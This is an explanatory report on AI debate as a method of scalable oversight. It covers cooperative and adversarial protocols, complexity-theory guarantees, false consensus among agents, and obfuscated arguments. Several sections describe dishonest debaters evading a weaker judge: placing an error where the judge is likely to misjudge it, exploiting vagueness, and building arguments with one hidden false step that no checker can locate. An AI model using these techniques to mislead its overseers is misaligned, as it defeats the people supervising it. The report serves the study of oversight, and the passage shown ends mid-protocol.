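# Judging Reasoning Steps or Final Answers in AI Debate

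## What an AI debate is and what can be judged in it

An AI debate is a procedure in which two or more AI models, nearly always large language models in current work, argue about a question, and a judge, a vote or a fixed rule then settles the answer. The term covers two lines of research. In adversarial debate, debaters argue opposing sides and a judge, usually weaker than the debaters, decides between them. Its purpose is to help people supervise systems whose work they could not check unaided. In cooperative debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's responses and revise their own. The final answer comes from a vote or from merging the responses, and the purpose is to get more questions right.

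Designers of both have to choose how much of the reasoning counts when the debate ends. Some protocols compare final answers and ignore how the models reached them. Others make the judge or the debaters check intermediate steps.

### Adversarial debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game for two agents and a human judge. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The paper's example of an instruction for the judge is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is a way of training the agents, and after training a user can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

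Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped at the objection would miss the reply, so the exchange runs until one side sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind. Alice may not switch from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, because that concedes that Bali beat her first answer. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument through a very large tree of possible ones, and the judge never has to look at the rest.

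Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and his co-authors think that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. They also give a mathematical analogy in which a judge with modest computing power can settle questions far too hard for it to solve alone.

In recent experiments, a smaller or older model often stands in for the human judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), for example, two copies of Opus 4.6 debate and Opus 4.5 judges. One copy, the proposer, writes a solution. The other, the critic, says whether it agrees, and both then make two rounds of speeches. The format is somewhat less strictly adversarial because a critic that finds nothing wrong can agree. Opus 4.5 labels the solution correct or incorrect, and a developer could use that label as a training reward.

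### Cooperative debate

The standard method for cooperative debate, which has no judge, comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). In most of the paper's experiments, three copies of one ChatGPT model first solve a problem independently. Each copy then receives a prompt containing the others' full responses and a request for an updated answer. This step can be repeated for any number of rounds.

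In one example from Du and colleagues, two agents must count the gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent answers 225 and the second answers 595, which is correct. After reading the second agent's solution, the first changes its answer to 560, which is still wrong. A round later it adopts 595, saying it agrees with the other agent. No judge chose between the answers; the agents converged on their own, as they usually do in this setup. Du and colleagues found the agents rather "agreeable" and suspected that instruction tuning or training on human feedback was the cause. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates.

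Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *RECONCILE*, replaced the identical copies with different models (ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2) and had each one attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to its answer. Discussion lasts at most three rounds and stops early if everyone agrees. The team's answer is the one with the greatest total confidence behind it:

$$\hat{a}=\arg\max_a \sum_i f(p_i)\,\mathbf{1}[a_i=a]$$

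where $a_i$ is agent $i$'s answer, $p_i$ its stated confidence, and $f$ a function that rescales confidences before the count.

Both families are called debate and use some of the same methods, so results about one can easily be misapplied to the other. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making AI agents' reasoning auditable, warns that the theoretical guarantees for debate assume a formal protocol, optimal play and a specified kind of judge, and that ordinary discussion among language models meets none of these conditions by default. Some protocols have features of both families. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the stronger models cooperate, but for the same purpose as in adversarial debate, which is to reduce their disagreement to a simple point that a weaker judge can check.

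### Answers, a disputed step, or every step

A simple arithmetic problem shows how judging the reasoning steps differs from judging the final answer. A shop cuts the price of a 40-dollar item by 25 percent and then adds 10 percent tax. What does the buyer pay?

Agent A works in dollars. The discount is 10, the sale price is 30, the tax on 30 is 3, and the total is 33, which is right. Agents B and C work in percentages. The price falls by 25 percent and tax adds 10 percent, so the net change is minus 15 percent; 15 percent of 40 is 6, and the total is 34. Their arithmetic after the word "so" is faultless. The mistake is the "so" itself, because the 25 percent is a share of 40 dollars and the 10 percent a share of 30, and one cannot add shares of different amounts. (The true net change is minus 17.5 percent.)

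**Answer-level scrutiny** means comparing, voting on or judging final answers without checking the steps that led to them. A majority vote gives the wrong answer, 34, by two to one. Chen and colleagues' weighted vote would pick A's correct answer only if A's rescaled confidence exceeded that of B and C combined, for example 0.9 against 0.5 and 0.3. If B and C are about as confident as A, weighting doesn't change the result. The agents may have read one another's working before they voted, and A's working might have changed B's mind, but that is an effect of the discussion. The majority vote itself uses only the three final answers.

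In a **disputed-step check**, the debaters narrow their disagreement until the judge has one step to check. A and B agree that the discount is worth 10 dollars but disagree about the tax. A says it is 3 dollars, while B's total implies 4, since 40 − 10 + 4 = 34. Everything else follows from the tax, so the judge only has to decide whether the 10 percent applies to 30 dollars or to 40. Anyone who knows that shops charge tax on the sale price can answer this without working through either solution, and the fact that two agents support 34 doesn't affect the answer.

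Irving and colleagues narrow a dispute over a long calculation by repeated halving. One debater states the calculation's result and its midpoint, the other says which half contains the error, and they repeat this until one elementary step remains. Disputes are harder to locate in ordinary prose. *Where Reasoning Diverges* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a cooperative protocol for locating them in questions that require a chain of facts. A model splits each agent's solution into an ordered list of single claims. Another model call finds the earliest point where the lists conflict, and the agents debate only the reasoning up to that point. A resolver then proposes a replacement claim, which the system accepts only if it keeps to the question's subject and relation and every supporting quotation appears word for word in the source text. The agents discard what they built on the disputed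 claim and reason again from the corrected one. If the replacement fails the test, the protocol uses a majority vote instead.

In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) merge the agents' solutions into one tree, in which shared steps form the trunk and disagreements form branches. A separate auditor model then compares the branches where they split. The auditor gets the shared steps before the split and a few steps after it.

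In a **full step audit**, someone examines every step of a solution, disputed or not. For the shop problem, that means four lines of A's working and five each of B's and C's. *DynaDebate* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cooperative version in which each agent checks every step of its peers' solutions for calculation and factual errors, and also checks the transition from each step to the next. Checking transitions matters because "the price falls by 25 percent" and "tax adds 10 percent" are both true, and a checker that took the lines one at a time could pass both without checking the invalid inference that joins them. A full audit takes more work, with fourteen lines to check instead of a single question about tax, and each extra check is another chance to reject a sound step or pass a bad one.

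The format of a debate does not always show whether the judge examined the reasoning or only the answers. A judge may have a transcript full of detailed argument and still decide by noting who disagreed with whom. Elasky and colleagues draw this distinction for their weaker judges, which can treat a critic's speech as a claim to verify or as testimony to summarize. A judge that accepts the critic's objection without testing it is examining only the answers.

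### False consensus

Du and colleagues noted in 2023 that debates typically ended in agreement, but that the models sometimes agreed on a wrong answer and still affirmed it confidently. In this report, false consensus means agreement by most or all of the agents on a wrong answer. It takes two forms, which call for different remedies.

In the shop problem so far, agent A is right and the majority is wrong. Yang and colleagues designed their auditor for this situation. When agents converge on the same wrong rationale, they call it "confabulation consensus", and they attribute it to shared training data, shared biases from alignment training, and prompts that push every agent the same way. If errors were independent, B and C would be unlikely to reach the same wrong number. But adding the percentages is an easy mistake to make, and copies of a single model may well make it together. A vote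 then rejects the right answer, while either kind of step-level scrutiny has a good chance of recovering it, because A's working can be compared with the others'.

Now suppose A makes the mistake too, so the vote is three to zero for 34. A disputed-step check then has no dispute to examine. Gao and colleagues' protocol stops without any debate when all the answers match, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has little information to use when every agent follows the same incorrect reasoning. Of the methods above, only the full step audit can still examine the faulty inference, which appears in all three solutions, because it also checks steps that nobody disputes. But the checker must recognize the fault, and a fourth copy of the same model may accept "25 off and 10 on makes 15 off" just as the other three did.

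In principle, adversarial debate offers another solution, because its rules can make debaters disagree when they otherwise would not. A debater who must argue against the answer 34 has a reason to look for the flaw. How much this helps depends on the format. Irving and colleagues allow both debaters to open with the same answer. In Elasky and colleagues' version, a critic that shares the proposer's mistake will agree with the proposer, so the judge hears no objection.

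Groups can also reach a unanimous wrong answer in different ways. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) uses the term "wrong-consensus convergence" for groups that begin in disagreement and settle on a wrong answer through discussion, and it separately counts groups that agreed on a wrong answer before any discussion. Agent A could start with 33, read two confident solutions that say 34, and switch. The result would look the same as if no agent had ever had the right answer, even though A had the correct solution for a round. A disputed-step check on the first answers would find the disagreement about tax, but the same check after one round of revision would find all three agents in agreement. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) likewise argues that safeguards applied after a debate depend on whether any disagreement remains. For the same reason, *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) sorts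 agents by whether their initial position was correct and whether it was in the majority or the minority, before examining how they moved.

Agents can also all be wrong without making the same mistake. In another of Du and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT and Bard work out how long a download takes when a forced restart sends it back to the beginning. ChatGPT says 120 minutes and Bard says 100. Both are wrong, but after reading Bard's attempt, ChatGPT arrives at the correct 160. Li and colleagues try to create this variety by giving agents different solution methods before they start. In the shop problem, one agent might have to track dollar amounts while another multiplies factors (0.75 × 1.10 = 0.825). An agent that follows either method correctly never adds the percentages.

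### How published protocols settle a debate

Most published protocols settle on answers. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies containing 151 distinct debate designs. Of these, 97 spell out how the debate reaches its final result:

| How the debate ends | Share of the 97 designs | What enters the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 46.4% | Final answers |
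| Consensus | 20.6% | Final answers, once all agree |
| Argument evaluation | 13.4% | The arguments, as a judge assesses them |
| Scoring | 10.3% | Marks or ranks given to responses |
| Weighted vote | 5.2% | Final answers, weighted for example by confidence |
| Average | 4.1% | Numerical answers |

Votes of either kind, consensus and averaging account for about 76 percent of designs, and none of them requires anyone to check a reasoning step. Roughly one design in seven uses argument evaluation. That figure probably overstates how often individual steps are checked, because a judge can evaluate an argument as a whole without testing any particular inference in it. A better sign may be the presence of a verifier, an agent that checks whether statements or intermediate outputs are correct. Motger and colleagues found a verifier in 6.0 percent of the 151 designs.

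Judges are much more common than verifiers. A judge makes the final decision in 39.1 percent of the 151 designs, and the group decides collectively in 52.3 percent. Many of these judges merge or choose among the answers of a cooperating group and are not meant to oversee a stronger system, so the 39.1 percent is not the share of adversarial debate in the sense used here. The survey covers only text-based debates among AI agents, and its search started from the phrase "multi-agent debate", a term used mainly in the cooperative literature. Its studies were gathered between March and July 2025, so the count does not include the protocols of Gao, Yang and Li and their colleagues, all from 2026.

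## Proofs that checking one disputed step can settle a long computation

The theory behind the disputed-step check comes from computational complexity, the study of how much time or memory a computer needs to solve a problem. Researchers have proved that checking a single step can settle a computation of any length if the debaters and the judge are idealized. The proofs cover only adversarial debate.

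### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program, $H$, that reads a statement and outputs true or false. $H$ must run in polynomial time, so its running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Theorists use this as a rough standard for what a computer can do in practice.

The yes-or-no questions that $H$ can answer alone form the class **P**. Testing whether a number is prime is one of them.

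If one agent gives $H$ an argument that nobody contests, $H$ can settle the questions in **NP**, where every "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check. For example, a school may want to know whether it can fit a thousand exams into ten time slots without double-booking a student. Finding such a timetable may take an enormous search, but $H$ can quickly check a finished one. If no such timetable exists, the agent has no comparable proof to show.

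An opponent extends the judge's reach further. With one statement $x$ from Alice and one reply $y$ from Bob, the question becomes whether Alice can say something that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another layer:

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

Here $q$ is the question, "$\exists$" means Alice has some good move, and "$\forall$" means it must work against every move Bob can make. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in **PSPACE**, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and the simulation of a physical process for exponentially many steps. Most theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP and NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved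 either.

One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting the primes up to a huge number. Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. They repeat this on the half he picks until the range contains a single number, and $H$ tests whether it is prime. There are more numbers of up to 300 binary digits than atoms in the observable universe, but the debate over them takes only about 300 rounds of simple arithmetic and one primality test.

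The result assumes optimal play, in which each debater always finds the best available move, however much computation that takes. In the example of counting primes, Alice has to know the exact count, and Bob has to know the exact count for every range she mentions. The best method that Irving and colleagues cited would need roughly $2^{150}$ operations for the full range. They called their complexity results analogies and did not expect trainable models to reach all of PSPACE.

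### Halving a dispute until one step is left

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) dropped the requirement that honest debaters have unlimited computing power. In their protocols, the honest side needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem directly, and it still beats a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. Under their definition, when the right answer is "yes", an honest debater A must get a "yes" from the judge with probability at least $c$, whatever B does. When the right answer is "no", an honest B must keep the probability of a "yes" to at most $s$, whatever A does, with $c > 1/2 > s$. This definition makes it possible to prove, for a given set of rules, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

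The simplest protocol applies the same halving to a program that runs for $T$ steps. A claims that the program outputs "yes", and B must dispute this. At each midpoint, A states the program's configuration, a record of everything that later steps could use, and B picks which half to contest.

Suppose the program adds up sixteen invoices, one per step, so that the configuration is simply the running total. A reads the eleventh invoice as 70 dollars when it is for 40, and reports a final total of 480 instead of 450. (A claim about a number works the same way as a "yes".)

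| Round | Steps in dispute | Midpoint | A's total there | True total | B contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | 8 | 210 | 210 | Steps 9–16 |
| 2 | 9–16 | 12 | 360 | 330 | Steps 9–12 |
| 3 | 9–12 | 10 | 260 | 260 | Steps 11–12 |
| 4 | 11–12 | 11 | 330 | 300 | Step 11 |

After four rounds, A has committed to a total of 260 dollars after ten invoices and 330 after eleven, so invoice 11 should be for 70 dollars. The judge checks it, sees that it is for 40, and rules against A without looking at the other fifteen invoices.

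A cannot avoid being caught by changing the lie along the way. The disputed stretch always starts from a correct total and ends at a wrong one. If A gives a correct midpoint, the second half must contain an error, and if A gives a wrong midpoint, the first half must. B can therefore always choose a half with an error, and the last remaining step must be false. If A's total had been right and A had reported every midpoint honestly, each step would have been valid, and B would have lost whichever halves B chose.

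### How much work this saves the judge

For a program of about a million steps, repeatedly halving the disputed stretch takes twenty rounds and leaves one step for the judge to check. The judge must also check that each configuration A stated is well formed, so the judge's total time grows with $S \log T$, where $S$ is the program's memory use and $T$ is its number of steps. Each honest debater does work of order $T \log T$.

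Recomputing the answer would take all $T$ steps. If every step required a human opinion, it would also take $T$ human opinions, while the debate needs a fixed number however long the program runs. Auditing every step takes the judge about as much work as recomputing, because the judge has to check all $T$ lines. An audit saves work only when a solution is harder to find than to check, as with the exam timetable. But unlike the halving protocol, an audit does not depend on B to locate the error.

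Halving is harder to use when configurations are large, because the judge must read one in every round. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' alternative, cross-examination, A writes out the whole computation at once. B then names one line, and the judge reads only that line and the earlier entries it uses. The rules also let the judge and the debaters question separate copies of A and B that cannot communicate, which makes it harder for a dishonest debater to tailor each answer to the latest objection.

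*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge in such a debate needs to read at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits for a computation made of $s$ elementary logic gates. With about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate B is pointing at and three more for the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. A full audit would read the output of every gate. The paper also shows that if the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input, the judge must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits, because $\ell$ yes-or-no readings can lead to at most $2^\ell$ different places. For computations with polynomially many gates, then, no debate format can reduce the judge's reading by more than a constant factor compared with cross-examination.

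### When the judge relies on noisy human opinion

Many steps in a real argument have no mechanical test. Whether a contract clause is ambiguous, for instance, is a matter of opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how it reached the answers. The judge's questions to the oracle go to actual people, while the debaters rely on their own learned predictions of what people would say, so only the judge's questions take human time. After training, the two models still debate each new question, but no human takes part, and the user accepts A's output unless B objects.

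People disagree with one another, so the oracle has to be random. It picks a rater and reports that rater's answer. In this version, A states the probability that a rater would answer "yes" at each step of the computation. A and B each contribute a random number to decide which answer the computation uses, so neither can control the choice. B can stop at any step and challenge the stated probability. The judge then puts that one question to many raters and compares the share who answer "yes" with A's figure.

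Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A leaves out one study, saying that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in its method, and B objects. A wins if the share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise B wins, so nobody has to re-examine the rest of the review.

This version has a weakness that the deterministic one lacks. A could shade every probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect, and over a long computation the small distortions might add up to a different answer. The theorem therefore needs a stability condition. Let $M^O(x)$ be the output of program $M$ on input $x$ when it uses oracle $O$. The program is $K$-Lipschitz at $O$ if, for every other oracle $O'$,

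$$\sup_x \bigl|P[M^{O}(x)=1]-P[M^{O'}(x)=1]\bigr| < K\,\sup_z \bigl|P[O(z)=1]-P[O'(z)=1]\bigr|$$

In words, if the probability of a "yes" to each question changes by at most some amount, the probability of a final "yes" changes by less than $K$ times that amount. An average over a population is stable in this sense, since small errors in a few people's answers barely change it. Whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even is about as unstable as a result can be, because changing one answer reverses it.

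Under this condition, the judge needs on the order of $K^2$ human answers, however many steps the computation has. The honest debater's work is of order $K^2\,T\log T$. The judge says "yes" with probability at least 3/5 when that is correct and at most 2/5 when it is not, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap. Every $T$-step program satisfies the condition for some $K$ of order $T$, but debate would then need on the order of $T^2$ human answers, far more than asking people about every step, so it saves human effort only if $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

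The theorem shows that human effort need not grow with the length of the argument, but the number of human answers required can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol and $K = 1$, the judge must detect a discrepancy of about a sixth of a percentage point. The prescribed sample is about 20 million ratings of one question, so a developer could not run the protocol as written. A tighter analysis would lower that number, but detecting such a small discrepancy would still require a large sample.

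### Doing without the second debater

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted prover, with no opponent, can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any correct answer in PSPACE. His method needs a full mathematical description of the computation, so it fails when the computation relies on a black box such as human judgement. This limitation was the theoretical reason for adding a second debater.

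Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no short single-prover argument can verify every computation that consults a random oracle. Intuitively, if the result depends on every oracle answer, a verifier must check them all unless an opponent can point out a wrong one.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, found two kinds of computation for which one prover is enough. The first kind is robust, meaning that the result stays the same even if a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. The prover lists every oracle query in the computation, with its answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list so that it can't be altered later. The prover then gives a cryptographic proof that the computation, run with those answers, produces the claimed result. The verifier checks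 $2/\varepsilon$ randomly chosen entries against the oracle.

If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers are false, the chance that all these checks miss them is at most $e^{-2}$, or about 14 percent, and repeating the checks reduces it. Otherwise, the result is still right because the computation is robust. For a computation that tolerates 1 percent of wrong answers, 200 checks are enough for this bound, no matter how many times it consulted the oracle.

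*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show what robustness means for an ordinary argument. Suppose a claim counts as justified if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. If Alice says 66 papers do but the claim is unjustified, at least 17 of the 66 must be unsound or fail to support it, so checking one at random exposes her at least a quarter of the time. If she says 50 do, a single bad paper could overturn the conclusion, and a checker with no other information has to read all 50.

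Chen, Kalai and Xi can also handle a second kind of computation, which can be arbitrarily fragile but whose oracle must be a low-degree polynomial, a formula made of sums and products without very high powers. The prover encodes all the questions in one polynomial and all the answers in another. The verifier then tests whether they match at one random point, using a single query to the oracle. This works because two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a false list of answers almost certainly fails the test. A database can be converted into this form. Human opinion is much less likely to fit, because the verifier has to query the oracle at points that correspond to no ordinary question.

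These protocols do not need two equally able debaters, one of whom is honest. But the most efficient ones, including the two described here, are secure only against provers limited to polynomial time, whereas doubly-efficient debate is secure against a liar with unlimited computing power. The protocols also do little for fragile computations with an unstructured oracle. The sixteen invoices are a small example, since one misread invoice changes the total and a random spot check has only a one-in-sixteen chance of finding it. Debate finds it with one check because B already knows where to look. Chen, Kalai and Xi left open which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough and whether the protocols run efficiently in practice.

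### What debates between language models may lack

All these results start from a computation with well-defined steps. In the invoice example, one number holds everything later steps need, but the halfway point of a legal argument also includes how each side reads key terms and which assumptions neither has written down. A debater could give a midpoint that looks complete and leave the error in something unstated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note a related limitation, that the models must be able to write out their reasoning in a form that people could have judged correctly, given enough time and care. Arguments that weigh many pieces of weak evidence are also difficult. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarize the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works when the pieces combine by something as simple as addition, but Irving and colleagues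 were unsure that it works in general.

The judge also has to be right about the small step. In the deterministic protocol, the verdict depends on one check, so a mistake there makes the whole verdict wrong. A judge's average accuracy on single steps overstates how reliable the verdict is, because a dishonest debater can choose where to put the error and will prefer a step the judge tends to get wrong. The noisy-oracle theorem does not solve this, because it defines the right answer by what raters say, so a misconception shared by most raters counts as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed such systematic bias as an open problem in their conference slides. Experiments are needed to find out how often models and people misjudge single steps.

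Small steps can be hard to judge even for a careful person. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long that comes down to one inference about "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who has never met these terms may still see that the conclusion follows from premises both sides accept. They admit that this example should leave readers uneasy, since a debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that an AI's advantage over people probably lies less in computing power than in having learned facts about the world that people have not. If so, breaking an argument into smaller pieces may not help, because a single piece can rest on a fact the judge cannot check.

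Lechner and colleagues also object that the earlier proofs show only that a winning honest strategy exists, while a developer also needs the training process to find it. In their model, the debaters do not know the judge's standards in advance and must learn them from verdicts. For some problems, debaters who compete never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate to learn from the judge make only a fixed number of mistakes. The model also has problems on which a learner makes $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, but $k$ wrong verdicts force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to $d \times k$. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the correct labels except for $k$ corrupted ones, the best methods make about $k$ mistakes plus a smaller term. Irving and colleagues had described a different way for training to fail. Both debaters become honest and forget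 how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, so the first one to start lying again beats the other.

Finally, B has to be able to find the error. In the invoice example, B knew the true total at every midpoint. If B could only guess, it would choose the wrong half at some point in fifteen debates out of sixteen, and the judge would approve a valid step and a false total. With a million steps, guessing would almost never succeed. Requiring B to object doesn't help if B has misread the same invoice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorems avoid this problem by assuming that an honest B can always rerun the whole computation and compare. Nobody can rerun a long prose argument this way, and in an obfuscated argument neither debater can feasibly find the flaw, even if both suspect there is one.

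## When neither debater can find the wrong step

Researchers knew early on that a debater with limited computing power might fail to find an opponent's error. Experiments with human debaters then showed that a dishonest debater can often cause this failure on purpose when arguing in plain English about short physics puzzles.

### Debates between people about physics

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI tried adversarial debate with people in every role (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*, 2020). Two debaters who understood a physics problem well stood in for highly capable AI systems. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. A judge who found the problem confusing had ten minutes to read the debate and pick a side. One question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts.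 (It stays the same.) The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time because it was looking for rules that give honesty a systematic advantage, which a slight improvement over a baseline would not have shown.

In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing short passages of free text. This did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The opponent asked what "density varying" meant and added a new question to change the subject. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

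The team therefore made the debates recursive, which lets a judge check a single disputed step in an argument written in ordinary prose. In each round, both sides support their position with two to four brief claims and object to the other side's claims. The next round is entirely about one of the disputed claims. After a few rounds, the judge rules on the last, very narrow claim, and whoever wins that round wins the debate.

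Recursion let dishonest debaters benefit from being vague. One argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over. The debater could say "the iceberg" meant the ice alone if the opponent denied that the displacement increases, or the ice and the air together if the opponent denied that water spills over. To prevent this, the team added cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent that has not seen the later rounds. With human debaters, a teammate who has read only the early rounds can take the copy's place.

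These rules still left a problem, which appeared when Barnes argued both sides of a question about two pipes squirting water. She was confident that without friction both must squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that one pipe squirts farther. She was fairly sure the second argument was wrong but could not find the mistake, and under the team's rules, an argument that the opponent cannot fault counts as correct.

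### One false claim among twenty

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) calls an argument obfuscated when neither debater can find the wrong step. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with 20 sub-claims, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. If the honest critic may contest only one and picks at random, the critic finds the false one 5 percent of the time. In the other 95 percent of debates, the judge examines a true sub-claim, correctly finds it true, and rules for the wrong side. If each of the 20 rests on 20 smaller claims, with one false claim among the 400, the critic's chance of finding it falls to 1 in 400.

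A disputed-step check takes little work only if the critic knows where to look, as B did with the sixteen invoices. Here, an honest critic can say only that each sub-claim is probably right and one of them is wrong. A dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument, so the judge learns very little from the one sub-claim the critic contests. If half of all such arguments are dishonest and a randomly contested sub-claim holds up, the judge should still put the chance that this argument is dishonest at about 49 percent.

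These arguments are easy to produce because the dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false statement $F$, the debater picks a statement $A$ that has about a 50 percent chance of being true, and claims both "$A$" and "$A$ implies $F$". The first claim is false if $A$ is false, and the second is false if $A$ is true, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. So exactly one claim is false, but nobody knows which without knowing whether $A$ is true. The debater can split each claim the same way, for example by replacing "$A$" with "$B$ implies $A$" and "if $B$ implies $A$, then $A$". After four rounds of splitting there are 16 claims, and after five there are 32, still with only one false.

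Barnes and Christiano also illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a large number from a factoring challenge. A fast test proves that it is not prime, but nobody knows a feasible way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can say that it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above $X$, so it must be prime. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to make progress on factoring it to know which. They do not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest side could probably convince a judge that the primality test is much easier to check than the search for factors, but they found the physics arguments harder to tell apart.

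Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so a judge who rejected all such arguments could reject honest ones too. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of the physics questions, one reached about 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. The two sides also assigned very similar probabilities to the most detailed claims, and the largest gap was between about 100 percent and 96 percent. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99 percent confident about a single claim to favor the honest side.

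These experiments show that people can build obfuscated arguments, but they provide less evidence about how often such arguments would succeed. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct one for every physics question they were studying. But when a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically.

### Auditing everything, or judging only the answer

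A reliable checker would find the false sub-claim by auditing every step, but this would take 20 checks instead of one. Barnes and Christiano point out that a developer who can check that many steps doesn't need complicated debate rules, because both debaters can write out their whole arguments and a model trained to imitate human judgement can look for flaws. When a developer can't check that many steps, they argue, debate can be trusted only if random checks would expose a false conclusion, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to change the conclusion.

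Doubly-efficient debate also requires one debater to write out the whole argument in steps that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why this can be impractical. A model may have learned shortcuts from its training data that nobody can check directly. Suppose its reasoning takes 1,000 steps that rely on these shortcuts, and each step would take 1,000 lines to justify to a person. The full argument would then have a million lines. A recursive debate would need only about 2,000 lines, for the 1,000 original steps and the justification of one of them, but the critic has to know which step to challenge.

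Looking only at the answers would not help the judge in most adversarial debates, because each side gives one answer and there is no majority to follow. Barnes and colleagues compare choosing the better-looking answer to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect work. They also considered having the judge weigh one whole argument against the other. In the debate about the pipes, the point about perpetual motion might then have won because it was simpler. They preferred a ruling on one small claim because they expected it to work better in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

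Answer-level scrutiny has an advantage when something other than the debaters' arguments can test the answer. The primality test shows that RSA-2048 is not prime, no matter how cleverly someone argues that it is. But checking one random step of the obfuscated argument would probably find no error. Answer-level scrutiny can also work well in cooperative debate, where agents have no assigned side to defend. If several models run the test, they will all answer "not prime", and a vote will be right.

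### Asking the critic for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate is designed to keep the efficiency of recursion without requiring the critic to find the error. The protocol appeared in 2025, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a corrected version. Alice, the prover, states an answer and breaks her argument into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Alice then has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

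The debate begins with Alice's answer and Bob's probability for it. Each round then has four steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob assigns probabilities to the sub-claims, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of the others.
3. The rules compare what these new probabilities imply about the current claim with Bob's earlier probability for it. Alice gains if the difference is in the direction she named and loses if it is in the other direction.
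4. Alice chooses one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities. If $k$ counts the rounds down to 0, Alice's reward in round $k$ is

$$r_k=\rho^{-k}\,a_k\,(v_k-\hat p_k)$$

where $\hat p_k$ is Bob's earlier probability for the claim. The number $a_k$ is 1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if she called it too high, and 0 if she accepted it. The value $v_k$ is 1 or 0, depending on whether the claim comes out true in a random draw from Bob's new probabilities or, in the last round, in the judge's opinion. The constant $\rho$ is greater than 1 in the cases of interest, so later rounds count for more. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's.

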